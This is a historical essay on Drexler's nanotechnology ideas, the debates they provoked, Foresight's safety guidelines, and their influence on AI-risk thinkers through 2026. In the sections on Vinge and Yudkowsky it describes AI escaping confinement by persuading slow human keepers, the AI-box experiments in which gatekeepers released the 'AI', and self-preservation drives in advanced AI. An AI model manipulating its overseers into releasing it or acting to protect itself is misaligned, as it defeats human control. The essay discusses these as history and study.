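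Drexler and Garfinkel disagreed most sharply over a ring of four carbon atoms in one of Drexler's computer designs. Rick Danheiser, another MIT chemist, had told Garfinkel that some of Drexler's structures could not exist. The ring begins to react at only 25 degrees above absolute zero, which Garfinkel took to mean that it falls apart. Drexler explained that it reacts with other rings of the same kind, which it could not do if the machine held them apart. He telephoned Danheiser, who, by Drexler's account, agreed with him. This was close to how a fact forum was supposed to work, with the two sides finding a specific claim, asking someone competent, and removing it from the dispute.

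Drexler won that point, but Garfinkel had a better one. He wrote that chemistry is mostly about where electrons go, and that mechanical models leave electrons out. Drexler conceded that such models describe how molecules vibrate and rotate but not how they react. Asked how a few tools could make a wide range of products, he replied that organic chemists, living things and home workshops all do this. That is true, but it doesn't show that a particular tool will release a particular fragment at the right spot.

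Garfinkel also complained that Drexler could replace any design that failed with another. This is a fair criticism of debates about single molecules, but it would apply less to objections to the whole class of designs, such as an argument that no tool could reliably place a reactive fragment.

Danheiser had his own idea for a medical "submarine", an antibody attached to a molecule of snake venom that would find and destroy cancer cells. It would not need gears or the ability to copy itself. Doctors now treat some cancers with antibodies that carry poisons, so in this case the chemists' version of nanotechnology came into use before Drexler's.

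### *Nanosystems* and the Feynman Prizes

Drexler published a fuller technical answer, *Nanosystems*, in 1992. He had relied heavily on the cell in *Engines of Creation* as proof that molecular machines were possible, but now he tried to show from physics and known chemistry how stiff, strong and accurate machines without biological parts could be.

Vibration is a good example. Heat makes the tip of an arm jiggle around its intended position, and the typical distance (one standard deviation) is

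σ = √(k_B T / k),

where T is the absolute temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and k is the stiffness of the arm. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 2.6 newtons per metre jiggles by 0.04 nanometres, the limit Drexler had given in 1989. Neighbouring sites on a diamond surface are about 0.25 nanometres apart, so suppose that the tip picks the wrong site if it strays more than half that distance along one direction. It would do so about once in 560 attempts, which would ruin a product made of millions of atoms. An arm about four times as stiff, at 10 newtons per metre, halves the jiggle to 0.02 nanometres, and the error rate falls to about one in 2.4 billion.

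So Silby's objection doesn't rule out assemblers, but it does mean the arm has to be stiff. The calculation covers only the tip's position. It assumes that the right reaction follows once the fragment is in the right place, and Garfinkel's point about electrons applies to that step.

In October 1993, the institute awarded the first Feynman Prize for work on this problem. Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, had made a computer model of a tool for pulling a single hydrogen atom off a surface, which would leave a reactive site where another tool could add something. The tool itself did not yet exist. The Foresight Institute (1993) gave him $5,000 and referred applicants who wanted to know more about the field to *Nanosystems*. The second prize, in 1995, went to an experimenter, Nadrian Seeman of New York University, who had built cubes and other shapes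 out of DNA.

In 1996 the institute set up a $250,000 Grand Prize for a working nanoscale robot arm and computing device, which nobody had claimed two decades later. From 1997 it also awarded separate annual prizes for theory and experiment. The annual prizes brought the institute closer to mainstream researchers, because it could reward good chemistry whether or not the chemist believed in assemblers. For the same reason, having distinguished winners isn't much evidence that assemblers will work.

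Drexler's picture of the machines also changed, according to the institute's history, from swarms of free-floating assemblers to a desktop factory, about the size of a microwave oven, that would turn purified chemicals into finished goods. Such a factory would not need to copy itself or operate in the wild. The institute also acknowledges in its history that the "gray goo" passage had become a major obstacle to scientists taking Drexler seriously, because they did not want to be blamed for dangers they thought impossible.

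### *Scientific American* and *Technology Review*

In April 1996 *Scientific American* published a sceptical six-page article by Gary Stix on nanotechnology and the institute's 1995 conference. Stix borrowed Richard Feynman's phrase "cargo cult science", which describes work that looks like science but lacks its substance. Feynman's son Carl wrote to the magazine to say that it had misrepresented his father's opinion.

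Merkle posted a full rebuttal on the institute's website in March. According to the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Debate with Scientific American*, which is openly partisan, the magazine demanded that the institute stop quoting the article online, and the institute refused, citing fair use. The editor, John Rennie, replied in May, but by the institute's account he offered no technical arguments. Later that month the magazine posted a new article, which the institute called a correction, with links to laboratories working in the field. In August the magazine printed four letters, three of them critical of Stix.

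The institute presented this as proof that hypertext publishing worked. It was a good example of a quick public reply, and the magazine seems to have shifted its position. But the web still lacked the automatic back links Drexler wanted, so the episode mostly showed what an organisation with its own website and energetic supporters could do.

By its November 1998 conference, the institute had attracted the respectable audience it wanted. About 300 people registered, more than 120 of them from universities and government laboratories, and the Nobel laureate Steven Chu gave the keynote. Yet *Moses of the Nanoworld* (MIT Technology Review, 1999) portrays Drexler as angry and isolated. He told the audience that there was "no controversy" about whether he was right, and that he had asked for technical criticism and found none that was valid. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides thought enthusiasm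 for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as real expertise grew. Richard Smalley, another Nobel laureate, credited Drexler's books with a tremendous effect on the field but called him "almost a bystander".

Merkle, by then a Foresight director, defended self-copying assemblers with robotic arms as the most likely route. He said computer scientists were comfortable with the idea, but convincing chemists and physicists would take time. The magazine also described the institute's links with cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Merkle was a director of the cryonics organisation Alcor, and Drexler sat on its scientific advisory board.

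The cryonics connection probably put some scientists off, but it has no bearing on whether an assembler would work. Whitesides's remark is more worrying for Drexler, because Whitesides was an expert in assembling molecules and had seen the technical case, but it is still a report of opinion. Neither side had done the experiment that would have settled the matter, which was to make a tool place reactive fragments one after another and see whether they stayed where it put them.

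### The Monterey guidelines

On 19–21 February 1999 the institute and its sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft safety rules. The twelve listed participants included Drexler, Peterson, Bennett, Merkle and Miller. They agreed on a draft and decided to discuss it within the Foresight community before releasing it. Robert Freitas then reviewed it, and Merkle and Neil Jacobstein revised it. Bill Joy, who had just published a widely read essay on the dangers of new technology, joined a discussion of version 3.6 in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The institute published version 3.7, which includes ideas from after the workshop, on 14 June 2000.

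The central rule in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Several design rules build on the safeguards of 1986, such as making machines depend on artificial "vitamins". Another option is to have machines copy themselves only while they receive a broadcast signal, so an operator can stop them all by switching off the transmitter. A replicator that carries its own blueprint should encrypt it so that any copying error scrambles the blueprint and the faulty copy fails instead of evolving.

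Under the guidelines, developers should also keep audit trails of what their systems copy, and only those who accept the guidelines should have access to the means of molecular manufacturing. Finished products should be available to everyone unless they threaten global security. Insurers could offer discounts to firms that comply.

The guidelines leave enforcement mainly to the industry. They are modeled on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) rules on recombinant DNA, which many privately funded laboratories followed voluntarily. Those rules are an odd example of self-regulation, because a government agency wrote them and made them a condition of its grants. Foresight had no comparable way to enforce its guidelines. Jim Von Ehr, who ran the nanotechnology company Zyvex, recognized this problem and proposed in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development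 of Nanotechnology* (2000) that funding agencies, even military ones, require a pledge to follow the guidelines before paying for advanced work.

The group did not endorse a treaty, though it saw reasonable arguments on both sides. It worried mainly that only the United States and other law-abiding countries would obey one. A completely effective ban could in theory avoid the risks, but one that was 99.99% effective would leave development to the 0.01% who evaded it. Engines of Creation makes the same case against stopping development at greater length.

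The argument is weaker than it sounds, because it works only if a small hidden group could succeed almost as fast as an open industry. A ban that keeps nearly all the money, chemists and suppliers out of a field might delay the remaining few by decades, which would help a lot if defences take time to build. The argument also counts against voluntary guidelines, since anyone willing to defy a treaty is unlikely to follow them. The best reply is that under guidelines, responsible developers would probably succeed first and could build defences. That may be right, but the guidelines include very little about what those defences would be.

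After the attacks of September 2001, Foresight's community acknowledged in The Kurzweil Library's *Nanotechnology* that the guidelines "primarily address accidents" and that deliberate abuse was harder to prevent. In version 4 of the *Foresight Guidelines*, researchers, companies and regulators rate themselves on scorecards, which also does little to prevent abuse.

None of the rules in the 2000 text covers AI. Drexler had expected automated engineers to design both the replicators and the shields against them, but the rules apply to human developers, who can lose their insurance or go to prison for breaking them.

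## Influence on transhumanists and AI-risk thinkers, 1990–2026

Many of the people who first wrote about the dangers of advanced AI knew Drexler, went to Foresight meetings or shared a mailing list with him, so it is easy to exaggerate his book's influence on them. The best evidence of influence is a writer's own account of what changed their mind. A citation or shared meeting proves contact, and sometimes shows that a particular idea passed from one person to another. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because several ideas in *Engines of Creation* were older than the book.

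### The Extropians

The Extropians were transhumanists, mostly libertarian and very optimistic about technology. They gathered around a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow started in 1988, and later around an email list. Drexler influenced the group, and an EA Forum post, *a double feature on the extropians*, lists him as a prominent member, along with Marvin Minsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the best-known writers on AI risk.

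The book's influence is clearest in cryonics. In a notice on the Foresight Institute's news site (2000), Alcor co-founder Fred Chamberlain pointed readers to a 1988 story about frozen people revived by nanotechnology. He called it one of the early stories inspired by *Engines*. A starter reading list from Nanotechnology Now includes *Engines* and *Nanosystems* alongside Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* and Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*.

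In *EP 6* of the podcast The Last Invention, the host says that today's talk of AI risk all descends from the Extropians. Muehlhauser (2012) gives a more believable history. He starts in 1863 with Samuel Butler, who feared that machines would displace people and recommended giving up machines, and he argues that the ideas changed gradually as they passed between many minds. The Extropians did discuss AI risk early. According to the Forum post, they had already covered a surprising amount of the modern debate in 1996.

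### Vinge's singularity

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge discussed Drexler's plan for AI in more detail than most. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called this a singularity because he thought our models of the world would stop working at that point.

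Vinge cited *Engines* and credited Drexler with "spectacular insight about how far technical improvement may go". He agreed that superhuman machines were near and dangerous, and repeated Drexler's warning that governments might decide they no longer needed citizens.

Drexler and Vinge disagreed about how to control intelligent machines. As Vinge described it, Drexler wanted to confine the machines physically or build rules into them, so that people could examine their results safely. To show why confinement would fail, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. During the masters' half-hour lunch, the prisoner would have 57 years to devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to his release. Vinge thought built-in rules would fail because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour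 machines without them. Drexler had used the same point about competition to argue that nobody could stop the technology.

Vinge didn't discuss Drexler's other safeguard, which was to have AI systems check one another. AI guards could think as fast as the system they were guarding, so it wouldn't have the speed advantage it would have over human guards. Someone would still have to make the AI guards trustworthy.

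Yudkowsky later acted out the confinement problem by playing an AI in a sealed computer and trying to persuade another person, in conversation, to let it out. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists three such experiments between 2002 and 2005, and the gatekeeper released the AI each time. He kept the conversations private, so nobody else can judge how he did it. Still, if a human can sometimes talk his way out, relying on a human gatekeeper to contain something smarter is a poor idea.

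Vinge had written about the singularity in *Omni* in January 1983, before *Engines of Creation* was published, so he did not get that idea from Drexler. In the 1993 essay, he quoted the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

### Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky already knew Drexler's subject well at 17. In November 1996, he emailed someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*. He described nanotechnology as the "materialist Utopia" and said that technologies for enhancing intelligence, his own subject, were far more powerful.

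In *Raised in Technophilia*, a 2008 essay on the Read the Sequences site, Yudkowsky recalls a debate in 1997 or 1998 about whether molecular nanotechnology would make attack easier than defence. Other enthusiasts expected defence to be easy, and some spoke of unbreakable walls of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky replied that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon and that people couldn't even secure computer networks. By the end of the debate, he had first noticed that the survival of intelligent life from Earth was at risk.

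However, he decided to build AI as fast as possible so that it would arrive before nanotechnology, rather than becoming more cautious about AI. He had already been planning to build it, and he now regards the decision as a failure to rethink his plans.

This is strong evidence that arguments about nanotechnology led Yudkowsky to take extinction seriously. It is weaker evidence that Drexler's book did, because the essay doesn't mention the book and the people Yudkowsky was arguing against sound more hopeful than Drexler was. Some of Yudkowsky's readers say he has credited *Engines* and Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* with making him a transhumanist. That would be direct influence, but the report is second-hand.

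In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. He had been thinking about an organisation for months before a Foresight meeting that May that might seem to be its origin. In *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky, 1999), posted that September, he asked the Extropians how the Extropy Institute and Foresight had begun, who had paid for them and what their charters said, adding, "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know." By January 2000 he had published *The Plan to Singularity*, which proposed creating an institution.

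On 18 May 2000, Yudkowsky released *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, a paper on building an AI that could understand and rewrite its own source code, through a short mailing-list announcement, *SITE* (Yudkowsky 2000). He had rushed the paper out for the Foresight Institute's gathering, which began the next day, and said he would take it there if he could print it. He signed the message as a Foresight Senior Associate. Foresight announced the paper on its new news site, Nanodot, and later described the notice as the site's first post. That seems slightly wrong, since three other notices appear below it in the archive, where older posts normally go, including one for a technical analysis of grey goo by Robert Freitas.

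The gathering was titled "Confronting Singularity", and AI was more prominent there than in the guidelines Foresight published the next month. The programme in the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) includes a session on "run-away AI" led by the AI developer Peter Voss. In his notes, Voss asked participants to assume that human-level AI was 5 to 30 years away and could reprogram its own goals, and he found it hard to see how anyone could contain it. Another session, listed under Bostrom's name, was on whether self-improving AI would run away or meet diminishing returns.

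Brian Atkins attended the meeting and a week later, in *Re* (Atkins 2000), praised it for networking and funding but not for its ideas. He wrote that few people there wanted to speed up the singularity, and he was disappointed that Foresight seemed to be staying with nanotechnology. He, Sabine and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July. The meeting may have helped them agree to do it, but I know of no first-hand record that they founded it or agreed to found it there. Foresight gave them an example to study and a place to meet, and it largely left the AI problem to others.

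The Singularity Institute and Foresight stayed close. The Singularity Institute published guidelines on friendly AI in June 2001, about a year after Foresight published its own on nanotechnology. *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length work on giving AI benevolent goals, included an endorsement from Drexler, who said it had begun to fill one of the greatest blank spots in the picture of humanity's future. *The Singularity Summit* (nemorathwald, 2006) lists Drexler, Peterson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky as speakers for the first Singularity Summit in 2006.

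### Joy and Bostrom

In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, Bill Joy recalled that *Engines* had at first made him feel calm about the future. When he reread it more than ten years later, after hearing that molecular electronics might soon be practical, he was dismayed by how little he remembered of the chapters on danger. He also found some of Drexler's safeguards naive. He argued that an active shield might attack the living world, as an immune system can attack its own body. Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous research, a policy Drexler had spent much of chapter 12 rejecting.

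For AI, Joy relied more on the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, so his views are good evidence of Drexler's influence on fears about replicators but not on fears about thinking machines. Joy attended the May gathering and appears in photographs of it in the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000).

Bostrom's 2002 paper "Existential Risks" did much to establish the study of threats that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He listed the ways the world might end suddenly, in rough order of how likely he thought they were. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, above nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence, and accidental grey goo lower down. He cited Drexler and thanked an audience at Foresight's April 2001 gathering for comments. In his 2005 history of transhumanist thought, Bostrom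 also gave *Engines* an important place, alongside many older sources including the biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the cryonics pioneer Robert Ettinger.

### Four habits of thought

Four of Drexler's habits in *Engines* recur in later writing about AI: reasoning from physical limits, expecting a sudden leap, asking who will develop the technology first, and arguing for defences to be built before the danger arrives. The evidence that later writers got them from him is uneven.

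The evidence for Drexler's influence is strongest on physical limits. Drexler called his method "exploratory engineering", and in a passage that Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*, he traced it to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who had worked out what rockets could do long before anyone reached space. AI writers took both the method and particular numbers from Drexler. In his 2003 paper on whether we live in a computer simulation, Bostrom cited Drexler's design for a sugar-cube-sized computer that would perform 10²¹ instructions a second. The notes for the AI session at the 2000 gathering give a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for the brain. If the units are roughly comparable, one cube could match between ten thousand and ten million brains. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who argued that almost any advanced AI would try to protect itself and acquire resources, drew on *Nanosystems*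 in a 2007 Foresight talk announced by Self-Aware Systems (2007).

The idea of a sudden leap came mostly from sources other than Drexler. Vinge quoted Good on it, and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had reported in 1958 that John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "singularity" in human history. In the Foresight Institute's *Engines of Creation 2000* (2000), the organisers rejected the popular view that nobody could make useful projections beyond a singularity. Hanson invited both Drexler and Good to comment on Vinge for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, but this shows little more than that he thought their opinions relevant.

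Concern about who will develop a powerful technology first is harder to trace to Drexler, because the race to build the atomic bomb had already made it familiar. Drexler worried about which states would lead, while Yudkowsky wrote on his website that the goals of the first mind smart enough to improve itself might determine the future. This closely resembles Drexler's idea of a leading force, but Yudkowsky derived it from the argument that a mind able to modify itself precisely will tend to keep the goals it started with. His earlier wish to build AI before nanotechnology is more likely to have come from Drexler's subject, since he says so himself.

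There is also good evidence for the last habit. According to Ralph Merkle's session notes from the 2000 gathering, defences against nanoweapons would need to be "ready and waiting" before anyone needed them. In 2002 Bostrom recommended speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, for example by deploying defences against nanotechnology before many powers could attack with it. His paper cites Drexler, and the recommendation is close to Drexler's plan. But Drexler was not the only available model, since biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA before any accident.

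### Smalley and the 2004 revision

While AI writers were borrowing from Drexler, chemists were still disputing whether assemblers could work. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that an assembler would have to hold many nearby atoms at once to control a reaction, and that there isn't room for that many "fat fingers". He also argued that the fingers would be sticky, so they couldn't always release an atom in the right place.

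Drexler replied in letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003, together with Smalley's answers. He said he had never proposed such fingers, and that assemblers would bring reactive molecules together in a chosen position, as enzymes and ribosomes do, without gripping each atom separately.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked what liquid it would work in. He argued that enzymes need water, so a machine based on them couldn't make steel or crystalline silicon. He also argued that without water or something equally complicated around the reaction, pushing two fragments together wouldn't reliably produce the intended bond. Drexler answered that his mature machines would work in a vacuum, where conveyors and positioning arms would replace the random motion of molecules in a liquid. Smalley thought Drexler had returned to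 the idea of mechanical fingers, and ended by accusing him and his supporters of frightening children.

Smalley overstated enzymes' need for water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in almost dry organic solvents. But Drexler's example of the ribosome doesn't prove that a dry machine can build with reactive fragments, and his 1990 reply to Simson Garfinkel had the same gap. The best evidence for Drexler's side came in 2003, when researchers at Osaka University used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical contact alone. This showed that controlled placement is possible in at least one case, though moving one atom at a time in a cold, carefully prepared sample is still very far from manufacturing.

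In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", in which they argued for replacing free-floating assemblers with desktop factories. According to the announcement *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a robot arm removed from such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. Phoenix said that only "a deliberate and difficult engineering process" could produce a runaway replicator.

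Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". The announcement blamed science-fiction writers for fixing on it, which was a little unfair, since Drexler had introduced the scenario himself.

The revision removes most of the accidental danger but keeps the rapid growth. If, for illustration, a desktop factory could make the parts for another in a day, ten days of doubling would turn one factory into 1,024, and twenty days into more than a million, as long as people kept supplying them. Phoenix and Drexler therefore worried more about a state using such factories to make huge numbers of ordinary, non-replicating weapons than about accidents.

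### The forecast in 2026

Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler or a desktop factory of the kind Drexler described. When he gave dates for his predictions, they were often wrong. According to a commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, he ranked last among seven futurists whose 1995 predictions someone later checked. He had expected assemblers, the revival of frozen patients, uploaded minds and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system by 2026. The commenter credits him with predicting in 1986 that a global hypertext system would be available within a decade.

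The first stage of the 1981 plan, protein design, has done far better. David Baker, who won the institute's Feynman Prize in 2004, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins. His laboratory now does much of this work with AI, so automated engineering has extended to molecules. Drexler was right that protein design was an important route into molecular engineering. It has produced new medicines, enzymes and materials, but it has not led to the dry, rigid machines of the second stage, and there is still little evidence that it will.

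Drexler's AI forecast looks stronger than his assembler forecast, although he expected the two technologies to arrive much closer together. AI has come first, as Yudkowsky wanted in the 1990s, before he understood why that order might not be safe.

### Drexler's later work on AI

Drexler later worked on AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. By then many AI-risk writers pictured a single superintelligent agent that rewrites itself, pursues a goal and overpowers everyone else. In his 2019 report "Reframing Superintelligence", Drexler argued that this was neither the only route to superhuman ability nor the most likely one. His alternative is known as Comprehensive AI Services.

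In this picture, developers automate their own work one task at a time. One system proposes a design, another tests it, a third looks for faults, and others build new systems. AI would still help improve AI, perhaps very fast, but the improvement would happen across an industry instead of within a single system. A user who wanted a new drug would get competing proposals and independent criticism, and none of the systems would need a lasting goal of its own.

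Much of this comes from 1986. The market of small programs in Agora had become a market of services, and Drexler still wanted AI systems to check one another. But he no longer focused on assemblers, and he was more definite that high intelligence doesn't require an agent with ambitions.

The obvious objection to Drexler's approach is that customers want agents. A system that can pursue a long task without asking for instructions saves more labour than one that stops after every step, and companies now sell such systems. They also often build many services on one general model, so the proposer and the critic may miss the same errors. Drexler can reply that a general model can still do a limited job, and that developers can use different models as checks. That works only if developers choose to pay to keep the systems separate, which competition discourages.

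Drexler has continued the argument in a series of online essays, *AI Prospects*. In "Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything" (2025), he argues that people expect intelligent machines to want to survive because every intelligence they have known came from evolution. He thinks training can produce a capable system without that drive, though people can also build systems that act as if they had it. In the essays of 2025 and 2026, he also considers how people might use the machines, not only how to control them. If AI greatly increases what every state can build, rivals might gain more from cooperating than from fighting over shares, and could use the new capacity for defences that don't threaten one another. This revives the political hope behind active shields, but relies less on one leading force staying ahead of everybody else.

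The Foresight Institute has also moved towards AI. In 2010 it held a conference on how molecular manufacturing and general AI might advance each other, and it now runs a grant programme for projects that use AI to advance science and safety. The programme's areas include security, privacy, decentralised cooperation, tools for better reasoning, neurotechnology, longevity and molecular nanotechnology. The institute planned to open two "AI nodes" in San Francisco and Berlin in early 2026, offering researchers funding, office space and computing power, and it lists a manager for the Berlin node among its staff.
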